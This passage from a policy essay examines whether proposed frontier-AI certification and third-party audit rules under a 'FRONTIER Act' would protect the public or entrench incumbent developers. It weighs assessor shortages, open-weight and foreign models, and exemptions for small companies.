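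Some start-ups object strongly. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that rules aimed at laboratories with many lawyers let incumbents write the rules and, in the words of Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), "close the club behind them". He is only one founder, and a company like his may never train a model large enough for the FRONTIER Act to cover.

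Groups with no frontier model to protect also support oversight. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute wants compulsory audits for all frontier developers, AP reports. The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants the government to be able to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models, according to Lau and colleagues. Leading developers' support for oversight therefore isn't good evidence by itself that certification would mainly serve them.

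The second premise is correct, as the calculation for the three companies shows. But a burden that is easier for incumbents to bear protects them only if it is large enough to change what a challenger does. An annual cost of 1.5 per cent of AI spending probably wouldn't do that, but a nine-month wait could.

Good evidence supports the third premise, up to a point. Anthropic published a legislative proposal in June and promised substantial money to support it. It has also begun embedded evaluation before anyone has set standards for what evaluators should see or how they should report, so its arrangements could become the model for everyone else. But the leading companies don't control the result. Anthropic and OpenAI disagree about whether an assessor's findings should be able to stop a release. Representative Josh Gottheimer wants government reviewers to examine the most advanced models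 because he thinks third-party audits alone aren't enough.

### Motive and effect

Evaluators' financial or personal ties to Anthropic matter if the same evaluators will assess its rivals, whatever anyone's intentions are. Much of the public argument, however, is about whether Anthropic is sincere. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) claims that the company's proposals would give evaluation to people with such ties. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Sacks and others question METR's independence on similar grounds, and that METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives.

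Anthropic has also accepted some costs that its rivals haven't. It postponed training its next model by at least six weeks and paused the general release of new frontier models. But in a post reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), Sacks argued that slowing down is good business, because companies face lawsuits over dangerous products and customers want predictable ones. Outsiders can't easily tell whether this explains Anthropic's decisions.

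A company's motives for supporting a rule don't determine whether the rule will protect the public or shut out rivals. Malone News' *What the AI Panic Is Actually About*, an opinion piece, describes an older example. Large Chicago meatpackers supported federal inspection from 1891 because it reopened European markets to American meat. In 1906 they got the Treasury to keep paying for the inspectors, while their smaller competitors had to meet federal requirements too. The packers' commercial motive doesn't show that inspection was useless to people who ate meat.

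A better test is whether a rule would make it harder for a challenger with an equally safe model to compete. Amodei has proposed making companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successor. Anthropic already waits 14 days. The longer wait would most slow the companies that use AI most in their own research, so it could hold back the leaders more than their challengers. Requiring companies to have dozens of permanent embedded evaluators would probably hold back challengers more.

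### Too few assessors

Even a cheap and fair assessment is a barrier to entry if too few assessors are available. Suppose three qualified teams can each complete six assessments a year, and established developers book 16 of the 18 places each year. If five newcomers need one assessment each, only two can get one in the first year, and the last has to wait until the third. That company may run out of money before it is assessed, even though no rule excludes it.

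Europe's rules for medical devices show that certification requirements can create a large backlog. Stricter requirements took effect in 2021, and manufacturers needed new certificates even for many devices they had sold for years. By October 2022 they had filed about 8,100 applications, but certifiers had issued only about 2,000 certificates. In 2023 the EU moved the main deadline from May 2024 to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the device. Some manufacturers withdrew products instead of recertifying them. The number of products withdrawn is uncertain, partly because much of the evidence comes from industry surveys about what companies planned to do.

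Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could release a model while waiting for an assessment, so a queue would do less damage than under approval regulation. A queue could still hurt late entrants. Once the IVO market has been open for a year, a company that enters the top tier has 90 days to retain an IVO, and missing that deadline could cost it up to $1 million a day. The bill makes no exception for companies that can't find an IVO with room for another client.

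The bill would have the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, report every year on how many IVOs there are, whether they can meet demand and what keeps new ones out. Amuse on X calls this "useful and late", because the first report could arrive after a few firms already dominate the market. The newsletter recommends that assessors publish their waiting times and give written reasons for a refusal. It also recommends letting developers take valid test results to another assessor, so that changing firms doesn't mean repeating a year's work.

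These proposals are sensible, and portable results would also make it easier for developers to leave a slow or careless assessor. A regulator could go further and reserve places for new applicants. In the example, reserving five of the 18 places for them would end their queue and leave 13 for established developers.

Strict independence rules make the shortage of evaluators worse. The FRONTIER Act, for example, reasonably bans companies from hiring an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against letting a handful of organisations control oversight. Training more evaluators could relieve the shortage, but only if they are free to work for companies other than the one that paid for their training.

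### Open-weight and foreign developers

For a company that publishes its model weights, the certification requirements may be a bigger obstacle than the fees. Nobody can recall published weights, so a law requiring developers to be able to withdraw a certified model would in effect ban open release of any model it covered.

The American Conservative suggests that open models may be the greatest long-term competitive threat to companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. A ban on open models would therefore help these companies, even if its only purpose was to stop people from removing safeguards. Exempting models far below the danger threshold would narrow the ban, but competition and safety would still conflict for open models near the threshold.

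Under the FRONTIER Act's revenue test, a company that gives its models away might not need a safety framework or audit. Meta couldn't avoid these requirements this way, because its advertising revenue would count.

The bill covers companies operating in interstate or foreign commerce, so it could apply to a foreign company that sells access to its model in the United States, but it would be difficult to enforce against one that only publishes its model's weights from abroad. American customers might then use an uncertified foreign model while a domestic challenger waited for its assessment.

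Sacks argues that such delays would let China win. Amodei says American developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. A wait of 60 to 90 days would use up between a sixth and a half of that lead if it delayed everything a company did. Amodei's waiting period would only stop companies from using a new model for further AI research, so the actual loss would be smaller. Requiring a certificate for all government contracts would put foreign and American companies under the same rule in at least part of the market.

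### Exempting small companies

Supporters of certification have three replies to the worry about barriers to entry. One is that tiered requirements spare small companies. Amuse on X warns that a laboratory with 12 engineers and a better training run couldn't absorb the costs that a large company can, but it accepts that new laboratories wouldn't need an IVO from the start. A laboratory that spends less than $1 billion on AI over three years wouldn't need an annual audit either.

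Public money could also pay for assessments. The June draft would have given CAISI $300 million over three years. That is $100 million a year, enough to cover the $5 million compliance cost for 20 developers if CAISI spent it on nothing else. Anthropic, which is paying for Accenture's work directly, says funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources. But the meatpacking case shows that paying the inspectors isn't enough to help small companies, which still have to pay for any changes the inspectors require.

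The remaining reply to concerns about barriers to entry is that very few companies can train a frontier model anyway. Sacks says Anthropic and OpenAI already have a duopoly. If so, computing costs and scarce talent keep rivals out far more than certification does, and the extra harm from an audit fee seems small. But having so few serious challengers also makes each one more valuable, so their small number is a poor reason to make one wait for certification.

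Exempting small companies creates a safety problem as training gets cheaper. Suppose a dangerous model takes 10²⁷ operations and $1 billion to train today, and better methods cut both figures to a third each year. After a little over two years, the same model would take fewer than 10²⁶ operations, so the FRONTIER Act wouldn't cover it. After three years it would cost about $37 million, and a company could build it without publishing a report or hiring an auditor.

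The Commerce Department would have to review the thresholds at least every two years, but it couldn't lower them, so the reviews wouldn't close the gap.

Supporters of the exemption can argue that old capabilities become less dangerous with time. That may be true of hacking, once defenders have fixed the flaws that a model with those capabilities can find. The argument is less convincing for pathogens, because vaccines and other defences usually take much longer to improve.

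A better exemption would depend on what a model can do. The government could offer a free screening test to developers well below the current compute threshold, and require a full assessment only for models that did well on dangerous tasks. If each screening cost $50,000 and developers submitted 200 models a year, the government would spend $10 million a year. Most small companies would avoid the expense of a full assessment and the queue for one.

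Screening could miss a dangerous model, and a developer with something to hide might not submit its model at all. A small company whose model did badly in screening would face the full cost of assessment when investors were most nervous. Public funds should pay for that assessment, and assessors should do it before an incumbent's routine renewal.
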